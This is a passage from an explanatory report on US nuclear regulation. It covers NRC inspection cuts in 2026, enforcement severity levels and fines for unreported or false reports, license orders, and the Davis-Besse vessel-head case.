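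The scram at Unit 2 was enough by itself to require Entergy to call the NRC within four hours under the telephone rule and to submit an LER by May 30. The NRC (2013) announced on April 8 that it was sending an augmented inspection team, the middle level of reactive inspection. The team finished on May 9 and discussed its results at a public meeting in Russellville that day. The NRC (2013) issued the team's report on June 7.

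Other inspectors then completed a follow-up inspection on February 10, 2014, to determine what Entergy had done wrong. On March 24 the NRC (2014) sent Entergy a preliminary red finding and a preliminary yellow one. The deficiency was in the preparation of the lift, including Entergy's failure to ensure an appropriate load test of the lifting assembly.

Entergy presented more information at a regulatory conference on May 1. On June 23, nearly 15 months after the accident, the NRC graded both findings yellow in its *Final Significance Determination of Two Yellow Findings and Notice of Violation* (2014). A final red finding alone would have put the affected reactor in Column 4. With one yellow finding each, both reactors belonged in Column 3.

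They reached Column 4, just short of unacceptable performance, because of a different problem. Defects in the plant's flood barriers could have let water into rooms containing safety equipment. The NRC issued a yellow finding for this, covering both units, in January 2015 and moved them to Column 4 that March. After a large team inspection in early 2016, the agency set out Entergy's commitments in a confirmatory action letter that June. It returned both reactors to Column 1 in June 2018.

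Extra oversight therefore continued for more than five years after the accident, although the NRC never suspended the license. The accident drew attention quickly, but the NRC took over a year to settle the color of the finding. If nobody had looked for the flooding problem, it could have gone unnoticed until a flood.

### The March 2026 overhaul

On March 25, 2026, the Commission approved the largest changes to the oversight program since it began. The staff had proposed cutting baseline inspections at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

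| Inspection area | Hours a year before | Hours a year in the staff's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, corrective action and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |

The old figures are for a nominal inspection effort, while the new ones are for the minimum, which inspectors can exceed if a plant performs badly, so the two are not exactly comparable. Part of the reduction had already begun in July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks.

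The staff proposed replacing a four-year cycle of engineering inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with one 175-hour inspection every year. In the second memorandum, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission decided to hold that inspection only every three years, which averages 58 hours a year. The staff had also wanted to drop a team inspection of how licensees find and fix problems. The Commission kept it, but cut the team from four people to two and set the inspection for every three years.

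Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* puts that team inspection at 35 hours a year. If the rest of the staff's estimates hold, these two decisions bring the total to about 1,160 hours, a cut of 42 percent. The NRC still uses the figure of 38 percent.

Inspectors will also check emergency drills every two years instead of annually, and visit fewer areas for fire protection. Flood protection no longer has its own inspection procedure, even though flood barrier problems put Arkansas Nuclear One in Column 4. The staff moved flood protection into the checks on bad weather and equipment alignment, where inspectors can still choose to look at flood barriers.

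### The case for fewer inspections

The staff argued mainly that plants have become safer while inspection hours have hardly changed. Between 2000 and 2025, the hours for a typical site fell by about 7 percent. Over roughly the same period, the yearly number of accident precursors fell by about 60 percent. Plants have had about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the program's first five years, despite a slight rise up to 2024. From 2015 on, there were on average about 70 percent fewer findings above green a year than before, partly because the NRC had changed some security thresholds.

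The staff also found that some inspections produced little. In ten years, the procedure for checking how licensees correct problems had led to 972 findings, 12 of them white. None of those 12 came from the large team inspection. Resident inspectors and smaller follow-up inspections had been more useful.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had asked for such changes in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), including that the agency drop duplicate inspections and concentrate on actual safety significance. NEI's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* puts the cut at about 40 percent and notes that more than 1,200 hours a year remain, along with the resident inspectors. Congress, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and the president, in Executive Order 14300, had also told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens.

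The trends in scrams and precursors are good evidence that plants run better than they did in 2000, but weaker evidence that they will run as well with far fewer inspections, because all the improvement happened under the old level of inspection. Better equipment and maintenance probably explain much of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much the inspectors contributed.

### The objections

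Some of the clearest objections come from the NRC's own staff. Their proposal acknowledged that without large teams studying a plant's design, inspectors may miss some hidden faults and the agency may be slower to notice declining performance. They also expected that publishing fewer findings could reduce public confidence. The NRC's Region III office did not concur in the proposal. The agency has not published the formal objection it received to the new screening test.

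The new test may also make it harder for the NRC to detect causes that recur across a plant's findings. The NRC identifies such a theme when a site has 20 findings involving human performance in a year, or 12 involving how it finds and fixes problems. Most findings are green, so if inspectors document fewer of them, a plant could have the same bad habits as before and never reach these thresholds. In January the Commission told the staff to reconsider the thresholds, but they were unchanged in the May manual.

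Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of two congressional spending panels, wrote the September 18 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. They asked the NRC how it would detect "reduced regulatory visibility" and what level of performance would make it restore a requirement it had removed. They gave the agency 15 days to answer.

These are reasonable questions, because the Commission has said only that the staff could readjust inspections after a "significant decline" in safety performance, without defining that term. The staff plan to complete a review of the new program in December 2028, and the Commission has asked for a wider assessment of the combined effect of all the recent rule changes. The staff can make most future changes to the program without a Commission vote.

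### What fewer inspections mean for self-reporting

A scram or a declared emergency would be hard to hide because resident inspectors will still notice it. The cuts to engineering inspections matter more for problems that someone has to look for, such as an error in an old design calculation. Licensees also have the most discretion over whether to report these problems. With about a fifth of the previous engineering inspection hours, the NRC will have fewer chances to discover that a licensee made the wrong decision about reporting.

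The NRC has also dropped its separate procedure for verifying performance indicators and moved parts of it into other inspections. The staff had found few errors in the data, and very few that changed a plant's column. This suggests that the past data were mostly accurate, but licensees reported them knowing that an inspector would check them.

Resident inspectors could make up for some of the lost hours. Their routine work falls by a net 232 hours a year, and the NRC plans to use that time for engineering inspections and event follow-up. This depends on having enough residents with the right training. In 2025, seven resident offices had less than 90 percent of their intended staff, although the NRC recorded an improvement on earlier years.

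Cutting either inspections or reports looks safer if the other is left in place. In 2024, NRC staff proposed ending six kinds of telephone report, relying partly on routine inspections to keep the agency informed. In 2025, NEI recommended both fewer inspections and fewer reporting requirements. Inspectors can find events that a licensee failed to report, and reports can alert inspectors to problems outside their planned checks, so cutting both removes some of the backup that each provided.

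It will also be hard to tell from inspection findings whether the overhaul has worked. The number of green findings fell to its lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic kept many inspectors away from plants, and rose again when inspections recovered. Fewer findings after 2026 could mean that plants are safer or that inspectors are looking less. Scrams and accident precursors will be better measures, but the NRC learns of many precursors from LERs, so it will need licensees to keep reporting fully to judge whether it can safely inspect less.

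## Violations, severity levels and fines, including for failing to report

The color of an inspection finding determines how closely the NRC watches a plant. Many findings also involve a violation, which is a breach of a regulation, the license or an order. The NRC handles violations under its Enforcement Policy. The Commission can depart from the policy in a particular case because it is not a regulation.

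The agency first published the policy in 1980, and the current version took effect on February 27, 2026. The notice of that revision (NRC, 2026) lists changes covering lost radioactive sources, actions against individuals and several examples of violations. It lists none to the basic steps for grading a reactor violation and setting a fine, which the NRC (2025) set out in the August 2025 edition. The Commission approved the changes on November 18, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025). More may follow, since the NRC staff must ask the Commission to approve any revisions that arise from the ADVANCE Act or Executive Order 14300.

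The NRC learns of violations from inspections, investigations, allegations and the licensee's own reports, so an LER can be the main evidence against the company that wrote it. Its regional offices normally issue notices of violation and propose fines, under the direction of the Office of Enforcement at headquarters. The Justice Department can prosecute some violations as crimes.

### Two tracks for reactor violations

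Most violations at an operating reactor take the color of the related finding instead of a severity level, and they normally bring no fine. If a mechanic installs a valve badly and the finding is white, the licensee receives a notice of violation and an extra inspection. The NRC considers a fine for such a violation only if it had actual consequences, such as a radiation dose above legal limits, core damage or the loss of a significant safety barrier.

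Under the other track, traditional enforcement, the NRC assigns each violation a severity level from I (most serious) to IV and considers a fine for Levels I to III. It uses this track for violations that had actual consequences, were willful, could hamper its oversight, or have no related finding. Missing and false reports fall under this track because they can hamper oversight, even if the plant was never in danger.

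The NRC can use both tracks for one event. At the hypothetical plant where a technician left a diesel generator's wire disconnected for 20 days, the finding would be green. If the licensee then failed to submit the LER, the NRC would assess that failure separately and assign it a severity level.

### The four severity levels

The table gives the NRC's definitions. The examples for Levels I to III apply them to a plant whose emergency diesel generators don't work because of a violation. The example for Level IV comes from the policy itself.

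| Level | Consequences that the violation had or could have had | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | A storm cuts off the grid and neither generator starts |
| II | Significant | Neither generator could have started for an extended period, but the grid stayed up |
| III | Moderate | Neither generator could have started for a relatively short period |
| IV | Little or none, but of more than minor concern | The licensee fails to make a report that 50.72 or 50.73 requires |

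In practice, the NRC would usually assign a color, rather than a severity level, to a violation involving a generator that was broken but not needed. A severity level would apply if, say, a manager had knowingly put off the repair and signed a record saying it was finished.

The NRC counts a violation as willful if someone deliberately broke a requirement, falsified information, or showed careless disregard for the rules. It may then assign a higher severity level than the underlying problem would otherwise warrant, and typically considers Level III or above. In choosing the level, it looks at how senior the person was, what they intended, and whether anyone gained from the violation. A false entry by a plant manager is therefore likely to get a higher severity level than the same entry by a new technician.

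Violations below Level IV are minor, and the NRC normally takes no action over them. But if a licensee refuses to correct one within a reasonable time, it becomes a more serious violation because the refusal is willful.

### Noncited violations, notices and conferences

Most Level IV violations, and most violations with a green finding, end as noncited violations. The inspector describes the problem in the inspection report. The licensee doesn't have to reply, but it must enter the problem in its corrective action program, the plant's system for tracking and fixing faults, and return to compliance within a reasonable time. These terms apply to licensees whose corrective action program the NRC has judged adequate.

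A willful violation does not normally qualify. The director of the Office of Enforcement can make an exception if a low-level employee acted alone, the licensee found the violation and promptly told the NRC, and its response was strong enough to deter other staff. A Level IV violation also does not qualify if the licensee's earlier repair should have prevented it and an NRC inspector found the repeat.

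If a violation does not qualify, the NRC issues a notice of violation. The licensee must normally explain in writing why the violation happened, what it has done and still plans to do to correct it, and when it will fully comply. It can also dispute the violation. For more serious violations, the NRC may require the answer under oath.

The NRC calls an enforcement action escalated if the violation is at Level I, II or III, or is associated with a white, yellow or red finding. Before deciding on a severity level or a fine, the NRC may hold a predecisional enforcement conference, where the licensee explains the facts, the cause and its corrective action as it sees them. The equivalent meeting for a colored finding is called a regulatory conference.

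The two sides can also agree to mediation. In its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), the NRC clarified that it expects a mediated agreement to include more thorough corrective action than ordinary enforcement would bring. A licensee may accept this in return for more say over the terms.

### How the NRC sets a fine

The maximum civil penalty, or fine, is $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC normally raises this maximum for inflation every January, but it left it unchanged for 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*.

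The NRC starts from a base fine that depends on the type of licensee and the severity level. For a power reactor, the base fine for a Level I violation is about $370,000, which is almost the maximum. It falls to about $296,000 (80 percent of the Level I amount) at Level II and about $185,000 (50 percent) at Level III. Hospitals and small companies that use radioactive material have much lower base fines, partly because they can do less damage and partly because they have less money.

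The NRC then asks up to three questions. Has the licensee had another escalated action in the past two years, or since the inspection before last if that period is longer? Does it deserve credit for finding the problem? Did it correct the problem promptly and comprehensively? The table shows the normal results for a Level III violation at a power reactor.

| Situation | Prompt and comprehensive correction | Poor correction |
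|---|---|---|
| Not willful, and no other recent escalated action | No fine | $185,000 |
| Willful or not the first, with credit for finding it | No fine | $185,000 |
| Willful or not the first, without that credit | $185,000 | $370,000 |

Suppose a licensee tells the NRC in an LER that a backup pump passed its test, but the technician had tested the wrong pump. Even though nobody lied, the NRC grades the false statement at Level III because the correct information would have led it to open a substantial inquiry.

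If the plant has had no other escalated enforcement action in two years, the NRC does not consider who found the mistake. Even if an inspector found it, the licensee pays no fine as long as it tests the right pump at once, corrects the report and changes the procedure so that technicians check the label first.

Suppose the same plant had an escalated action last year. The inspector found the mistake by comparing two records that the licensee's staff had read, so the licensee gets no credit for finding it. If the licensee responds well, it pays the base fine of $185,000. If it corrects the one report but never asks whether technicians have mixed up other pumps, it pays double, or $370,000.

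The NRC can fully double the base fine only at Level III. Doubling it at Level II would give $592,000, which is above the ceiling for a single violation on a single day. To exceed that ceiling, the NRC would have to cite more than one violation or charge for more than one day. It can consider daily fines if the licensee knew of a violation at Level III or above, had a clear chance to correct it and did not. At the full ceiling, fines for 30 days would total about $11.2 million, although the NRC can set a lower daily amount and need not charge for every day.

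The NRC can also depart from the table, for example by imposing a fine when it normally wouldn't. But it does not want a fine to make a plant less safe or put a licensee out of business, and it uses an order when it means to stop a company from operating.

An ordinary fine is small compared with a nuclear plant's revenue. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells its electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $185,000 in less than five hours. Its owners probably worry more about the publicity, the extra inspections and the effect on the plant's record.

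### What earns credit

A licensee normally gets credit for finding a problem before it causes an event, even if the licensee missed earlier chances to notice it. If an event reveals the problem, the NRC considers how obvious the problem was by then, whether the licensee was looking for it at the time, and how hard the licensee worked to find the cause. A licensee may therefore get credit when a generator fails during a planned test, because the test was an attempt to find such faults.

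A licensee can still get credit when an NRC inspector finds the problem, if the licensee could not reasonably have found it sooner. The licensee has to give the NRC evidence of its efforts, as the NRC will not investigate whether credit is due.

Licensees therefore get the credit for finding a problem, not for reporting it. A licensee that calls the NRC ten minutes after a scram complies with 50.72, but the call alone does not reduce any fine for whatever caused the scram.

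When the NRC judges how a licensee corrected a violation, it considers whether it had to push the licensee to respond properly. A licensee with several plants should also check whether the others have the same weakness. The NRC makes this judgment regardless of the plant's record or who found the problem. Poor correction brings at least the base fine unless the agency uses its discretion.

### Failing to report, and reporting falsely

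The NRC depends heavily on information that licensees collect about themselves, so it takes even accidental reporting failures seriously. If a licensee fails to make a telephone call required by 50.72 or never submits an LER, the violation starts at Level IV. The NRC usually treats it as a noncited violation, provided nobody acted willfully and the licensee fixes the reporting problem.

The NRC can raise the severity level of a failure to report based on how serious the unreported event was, whether the missing report affected an agency decision, and how senior the people responsible were. The violation can reach Level III if the report would probably have led the NRC to reconsider a regulatory position or open a substantial inquiry. A late report may get a lower level than a missing one, which gives a licensee a reason to report even after the deadline.

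The NRC will not normally cite a licensee for failing to report a condition that the licensee was unaware of, but it normally will if the licensee knew the facts and did not realize that they were reportable. In the diesel generator example, the licensee could not have reported the disconnected wire before the failed test on June 21. If its engineers then found the disconnected wire, worked out that the generator had been unavailable for 20 days and wrongly decided that no LER was necessary, the NRC would normally cite the licensee for the missing report.

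This is fair to a licensee that honestly didn't know about a problem, but it can also make not looking for problems safer than looking and then reporting badly. The NRC limits this advantage. A licensee that skips a required test has broken another rule, and one that ignored clear warnings may lose credit for finding the problem.

A report that leaves out something important can itself violate NRC rules. 10 CFR 50.9 requires information that a licensee gives the NRC, or must keep in its records, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects." A detail is material if it could affect how the NRC does its job. Leaving out that the second generator was also unavailable for six hours would probably be a material omission, but a misspelled name would not be a material error.

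The NRC normally takes no enforcement action over a wrong statement in a report if the licensee promptly finds and corrects it before the agency has relied on it or asked about it. This matters most for telephone reports, because the caller may have only a few facts and little time to check them. If operators had to get everything right within four hours, they would be tempted to say as little as possible.

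The NRC can propose large fines when it thinks people at a plant knowingly gave it false information. In November 2020 it proposed fines of $903,471 against the Tennessee Valley Authority over the startup of Watts Bar Unit 1 in Tennessee five years earlier. The violations included giving the agency incomplete and inaccurate information. The proposed fines were more than four times the total the NRC proposed for all licensees in 2025.

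### Does an honest report cost more than silence?

A licensee that honestly reports a small problem faces very little penalty, and staying silent would save it little more than the work of writing the report. The licensee of the plant with the disconnected wire would probably get a green finding and a noncited violation, with no fine. If it didn't report the problem and an inspector later found the maintenance records, it would face the same finding plus a violation for the missing LER. If it had hidden the records on purpose, the second violation could reach Level III or higher.

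The incentive to report is much weaker for a serious problem. Suppose a design error would bring a yellow finding, which costs the licensee $10 million in inspections, consultants and staff time. If the licensee hides the error and the NRC finds out, it pays the $10 million plus a double fine of $370,000. If nobody finds out, it pays nothing. Hiding the error is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 96 percent (10 divided by 10.37).

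Credit for finding the problem can't close this gap, because it only reduces fines and a yellow finding normally carries none. Since January 2026, a licensee that finds a white problem itself has also avoided being moved to a worse column in the Action Matrix. This doesn't apply to yellow or red findings, so licensees get less relief for coming forward about more serious problems.

If the NRC imposed the maximum daily fine for 30 days, not reporting would be the more expensive choice on average once the chance of discovery passed about 47 percent. The NRC could also shut down a plant if it no longer trusted the people running it, which might cost far more than any fine.

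The manager could also lose their career, since the NRC can bar individuals from the industry, and a deliberate lie can lead to prosecution. The company would get most of the savings from silence, while the engineer who signed the false record would bear much of the risk. Several engineers usually deal with a serious design error, so the manager would have to count on all of them to keep quiet. The chance that one will speak up is probably a stronger protection than the fines, though it works badly if the engineers are afraid of their managers. It also doesn't help when nobody has noticed the error, and the NRC's cuts to engineering inspections make it less likely that an outsider will.

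### Do the rules excuse too much?

The argument for leniency is that people record fewer mistakes if any record can get them punished. A plant's corrective action program depends on technicians writing down small faults, often their own. If each entry could lead to a fine, they would have a reason to fix the fault without recording it, and neither the next shift nor the NRC would learn about it.

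The NRC seldom fines anyone, as the yearly totals show. The 2024 figures come from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*, and the 2025 figures come from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions, all licensees and individuals | 73 | 71 |
| Notices of violation with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
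| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |

Operating reactors accounted for 23 of the 71 actions in 2025, or 32 percent. Users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals and industrial firms, accounted for 46, and fuel facilities for two. None of the 12 proposed fines was against a reactor licensee. The average fine was about $17,000, less than a tenth of the base fine for a Level III violation at a reactor. From 2021 to 2025, the NRC proposed an average of $311,400 a year in fines for everyone it regulates, less than the maximum fine for one violation on one day.

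In 2025, 56 of the escalated actions, or 79 percent, ended in a notice of violation without a fine. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC considers this a good result because it shows that most licensees find and correct their own violations. The figure is poor evidence for that, because a licensee with a clean record also pays nothing for a Level III violation that an NRC inspector found, as long as it was not willful and the licensee corrects it well. White, yellow and red findings normally carry no fine, no matter who found them. The share of escalated violations that licensees found themselves would be a better measure.

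The case that the NRC excuses too much is stronger when it decides in advance not to cite a whole class of violations. Pham's February 2026 memorandum on five kinds of telephone report covered past violations as well as future ones. It did not excuse licensees from submitting LERs, so most of the more serious events should still have reached the NRC in writing. In July the agency added a narrower memorandum to its enforcement manual, covering certain fire-protection and telephone-reporting violations that involve circuit breakers or fuses that could cut off more equipment than necessary during an electrical fault.

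It is reasonable not to punish a licensee for skipping a call the NRC no longer wants. But Pham also told inspectors that they did not have to document their use of the February memorandum, so the agency may have no count of the skipped calls. That count would have been useful evidence for the rulemaking on whether to abolish those calls permanently.

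## Orders that modify, suspend or revoke a license

A fine does not change the license. To suspend or revoke a reactor license, or to change one plant's license over the licensee's objections, the NRC normally has to issue an order. A reportable event under 50.72 or 50.73 does not suspend the license by itself, because someone at the NRC has to decide that the facts justify an order and sign it.

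### The legal grounds

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42*) allows the NRC to revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, for failing to run the plant as the license requires, or for violating the Act or any NRC regulation. The NRC may also revoke a license because of conditions that would have justified refusing it. It can learn of such conditions from "any report, record, or inspection or other means," which includes an LER. 10 CFR 50.100 (*Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*) applies nearly the same grounds to suspending or modifying a license, in whole or in part.

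Read literally, these grounds are very broad. A licensee that misses one LER has broken a regulation, so in theory the NRC could revoke its license, though in practice the agency would hardly consider it. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the NRC ordinarily doesn't suspend a license for a violation unless it was willful and the licensee has not adequately corrected it.

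The NRC must also follow the general federal law on revoking licenses. Before starting a case, an agency has to give the licensee written notice and a chance to comply, unless the breach was willful or public health, safety or interest requires faster action. Anyone whose interests the case may affect can ask for a hearing.

### Letters, demands and agreed orders

The NRC has several milder ways to get a licensee to act.

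| Tool | What the licensee has to do | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Answer under oath, normally within 20 days | None |
| Confirmatory action letter | Keep the commitments recorded in the letter | None |
| Confirmatory order | Carry out binding terms it has agreed to | The licensee gives up its right to one |
| Order without consent | Answer under oath, normally within 20 days, and comply from the date in the order | On request |
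| Order effective at once | Comply immediately | On request, while the order stays in force |

A demand for information helps the NRC decide whether to issue an order. The Commission decided that it does not have to offer a hearing on a demand, because a demand does not change the license (Chilk recorded the vote in *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*).

A confirmatory action letter records a licensee's promises but is not itself an order. A licensee that breaks those promises can expect the NRC to issue an order. The NRC can send a letter within days of an event because neither side has to argue about who was at fault.

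A confirmatory order also results from an agreement, but it has the same legal force as an order issued after a hearing. The licensee usually gets something in return. In 2005, for example, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company agreed to train contractors at its plants in raising safety concerns without fear of retaliation. In exchange, according to NRC's *EA-04-224*, the agency issued no notice of violation and promised not to count the matter against the company when setting later fines.

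### Orders effective at once

Under 10 CFR 2.202, part of eCFR's *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order*, an order must state the violations or the "potentially hazardous conditions" that justify it. The NRC can therefore act on a danger without first proving that the licensee broke a rule.

The NRC can make an order take effect immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful. The licensee can demand a hearing on the order and, separately, ask the presiding officer (the judge in the case) to set aside its immediate effect. To support that separate request, the licensee has to produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. NRC staff then have to persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect.

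The NRC spelled out these burdens in *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). As background to the change, it cited a January 2006 order that immediately barred a former Davis-Besse plant employee from the nuclear industry for five years.

The presiding officer can't pause the order while considering the request. Even if the licensee wins, the order stays in force until the Commission has reviewed the decision. A reactor could therefore stand idle for weeks under an order that later turned out to be wrong, which is one reason for the NRC to be careful about issuing such orders.

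Under 10 CFR 2.206, anyone can also ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a license. Within a "reasonable time," the director of the responsible NRC office must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The Commission can review a refusal on its own initiative but doesn't accept appeals from the person who made the request.

### Shutting down without losing the license

Reactors often have to shut down while their licenses stay in force. Davis-Besse's technical specifications, for example, allowed no leakage through the metal boundary that holds the reactor's cooling water. If such a leak was found, the operators had to shut the plant down completely within 30 hours. The NRC would not have needed to issue an order, hold a hearing or prove anything, because the licensee had accepted this limit as part of its license.

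After an ordinary shutdown of this kind, the licensee fixes the problem and restarts once the plant meets its technical specifications again. It doesn't normally need the NRC's permission to restart unless an order or a confirmatory action letter makes the NRC's agreement a condition.

The NRC has a separate program, Manual Chapter 0350, for plants that are shut down with serious performance problems. A panel of agency officials takes over from the normal oversight process, decides which problems the licensee must solve first, and checks the work before restart. Much of this happens in public. The NRC listed three meetings about Davis-Besse on October 16, 2002, including one to brief nearby residents.

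### Peach Bottom and the official count

In 1987 the NRC found that control room staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. GAO describes this as the only enforcement order to shut down an operating power plant in the NRC's first 28 years. Around 100 reactors were running for much of that period, so this was one order in roughly 2,500 reactor-years of operation.

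GAO seems to have counted narrowly. In March 1979 the NRC also ordered five reactors to shut down after engineers found errors in the calculations of how the plants' pipes would withstand an earthquake. Those orders were about a flaw in the design work, whereas the Peach Bottom order was about how people ran the plant.

GAO's count implies that NRC had not revoked any operating plant's license for cause by May 2004, when GAO published the report, because a revocation would also have shut the plant down. Arkansas Nuclear One later kept its license through three years in Column 4.

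### The Davis-Besse order that the NRC drafted

In 2001 FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident. The reactor vessel has a removable steel lid, about six inches thick, called the vessel head. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the machinery that moves the control rods.

In early 2001, inspectors working for the licensee of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of these nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole. That August, the NRC sent licensees a bulletin asking those with the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles, which required shutting down, by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

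By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 most vulnerable reactors without an inspection date that the NRC had accepted. FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection until the reactor's planned refueling at the end of March 2002. All six other operating reactors from the same manufacturer were already known to have cracked nozzles.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant by December 31, 2001. They sent it to the Commission on November 21, intending to issue it at least five working days later. The cover memo, NRC's *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* (2001), came from the director of the agency's reactor office. In the draft order, the director called the plant's state "a potentially hazardous condition," one of the grounds that 2.202 allows. The agency's lawyers had no objection.

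*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2002) reports that on about November 27, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president that the order had gone to the Commission and asked if the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, lower the cooling water temperature by 7 degrees Fahrenheit, keep backup equipment available, and assign an operator to respond if a nozzle failed.

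On November 28, 12 to 16 NRC staff met for several hours to consider the offer. In a first vote on whether to accept it or issue the order, three people chose the order. The manager running the meeting then asked them a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to fail before February 16. Everyone agreed it was not. Nobody kept minutes. The director accepted the offer the next day, and the NRC never issued the order.

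### The hole in the vessel head

The plant shut down on February 16, 2002. The inspection found about as much cracking as NRC staff had predicted. But in March, workers repairing a nozzle found a pineapple-sized hole in the head next to the nozzle. Cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. Over several years, leaking water had eaten through the steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

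The technical specifications had not required a shutdown because nobody had identified the leak. They allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources, and FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute. The plant's leakage measurements could vary by more than that from one day to the next.

Boric acid had also clogged air filters inside the containment, and in 2000 a resident inspector had seen pictures of rust and boric acid on the head. GAO found that the inspectors did not understand what these signs could mean and so did not fully pass them on. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections. In 1999 it had closed the office that reviewed operating experience from all plants, and in 2000 it stopped using its inspection procedure for corrosion programs because inspectors had seldom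 had time for it.

FirstEnergy had also given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about how thoroughly it had cleaned and inspected the head in 2000. The company's case for waiting until March relied heavily on past inspections. An NRC task force concluded that the agency might have found the damage a few months sooner if it had had the information the task force later uncovered.

### Two years out of service

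The NRC sent an augmented inspection team, which worked from March 12 to April 5. On March 13, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter, which Nuclear Engineering International described as confirming the company's own commitments to evaluate and resolve the damage. The letter made restart depend on NRC approval. The NRC then placed the plant under the oversight of a Chapter 0350 panel.

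The panel wanted more than a new head because FirstEnergy had put off changes that would have made the head easier to inspect for more than ten years, mainly because of cost. The company had also limited how much boric acid workers could remove in order to keep to its restart schedule. The panel therefore asked it to assess its safety culture, meaning how far people at the plant put safety first. In February 2004 the NRC still doubted that the improvements would last. It approved the restart that March on condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

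NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine more than a year after the plant restarted from the outage. It was the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed, according to NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), but it was less than 1 percent of the cost of the outage, which was about $600 million according to ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine*. Of the fine, $5 million was for restarting the plant in 2000 and running it without dealing with the leak, according to The Engineer's *Nuclear fine*. The remaining $450,000 was for the other violations, including the inaccurate information.

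The Justice Department treated the false information as the more serious matter. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for lying to the government (Toledo Blade, *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*, 2006). Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a former contractor (EHS Today, *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, 2006). A federal grand jury had indicted them for making false statements to a federal agency.

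### Was the NRC wrong to wait?

The Inspector General concluded that the delay stemmed "in large part" from a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also found that NRC staff had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting down a plant, although the legal test is only whether the agency still has reasonable assurance of safety.

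Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, replied for a unanimous Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He accepted that the staff should have documented their decision sooner, but called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." The bulletin had always allowed a later inspection if the licensee could justify it. The staff had judged the cracks correctly, and Meserve thought it unfair to blame them for corrosion that nobody knew about.

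GAO also criticized the decision. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown, so it used its guidance for license amendments, which sets out five safety principles. In September 2001, NRC staff thought the plant met only one. GAO found no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer changed this, and one NRC official called the offered measures "window dressing." The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until December 2002, a year after the decision.

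The two agencies also disagreed about the risk. NRC analysts had estimated that a failed nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water about 0.02 times a year, and that such an accident had a 0.0027 probability of damaging the core. Multiplying these gives a core damage frequency of 0.000054 per year. The NRC put the added probability of core damage from the seven weeks of extra operation at about 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, although seven weeks at the yearly rate gives about 0.000007.

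GAO compared the yearly figure with the NRC's guideline for license changes, under which the agency generally refuses an increase of 0.00001 or more per year. The NRC (2004) answered that it had never considered letting the plant run for another year, so only the smaller figure counted. The NRC seems right, since running for seven weeks adds less risk than running for a year. Even so, an inspection finding that added the same risk would have been rated white. GAO's consultants also thought the estimate so uncertain that its value was questionable. The estimate left out corrosion, and the NRC replied that it had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head.

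The NRC also pointed out that a shutdown on December 31 would have uncovered the same hole. But the delay meant the reactor ran for seven more weeks with part of its lid almost gone. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdown orders. It said that existing rules cover the vast majority of cases and that its most senior managers should decide the rest.

### Why the NRC so rarely suspends a license

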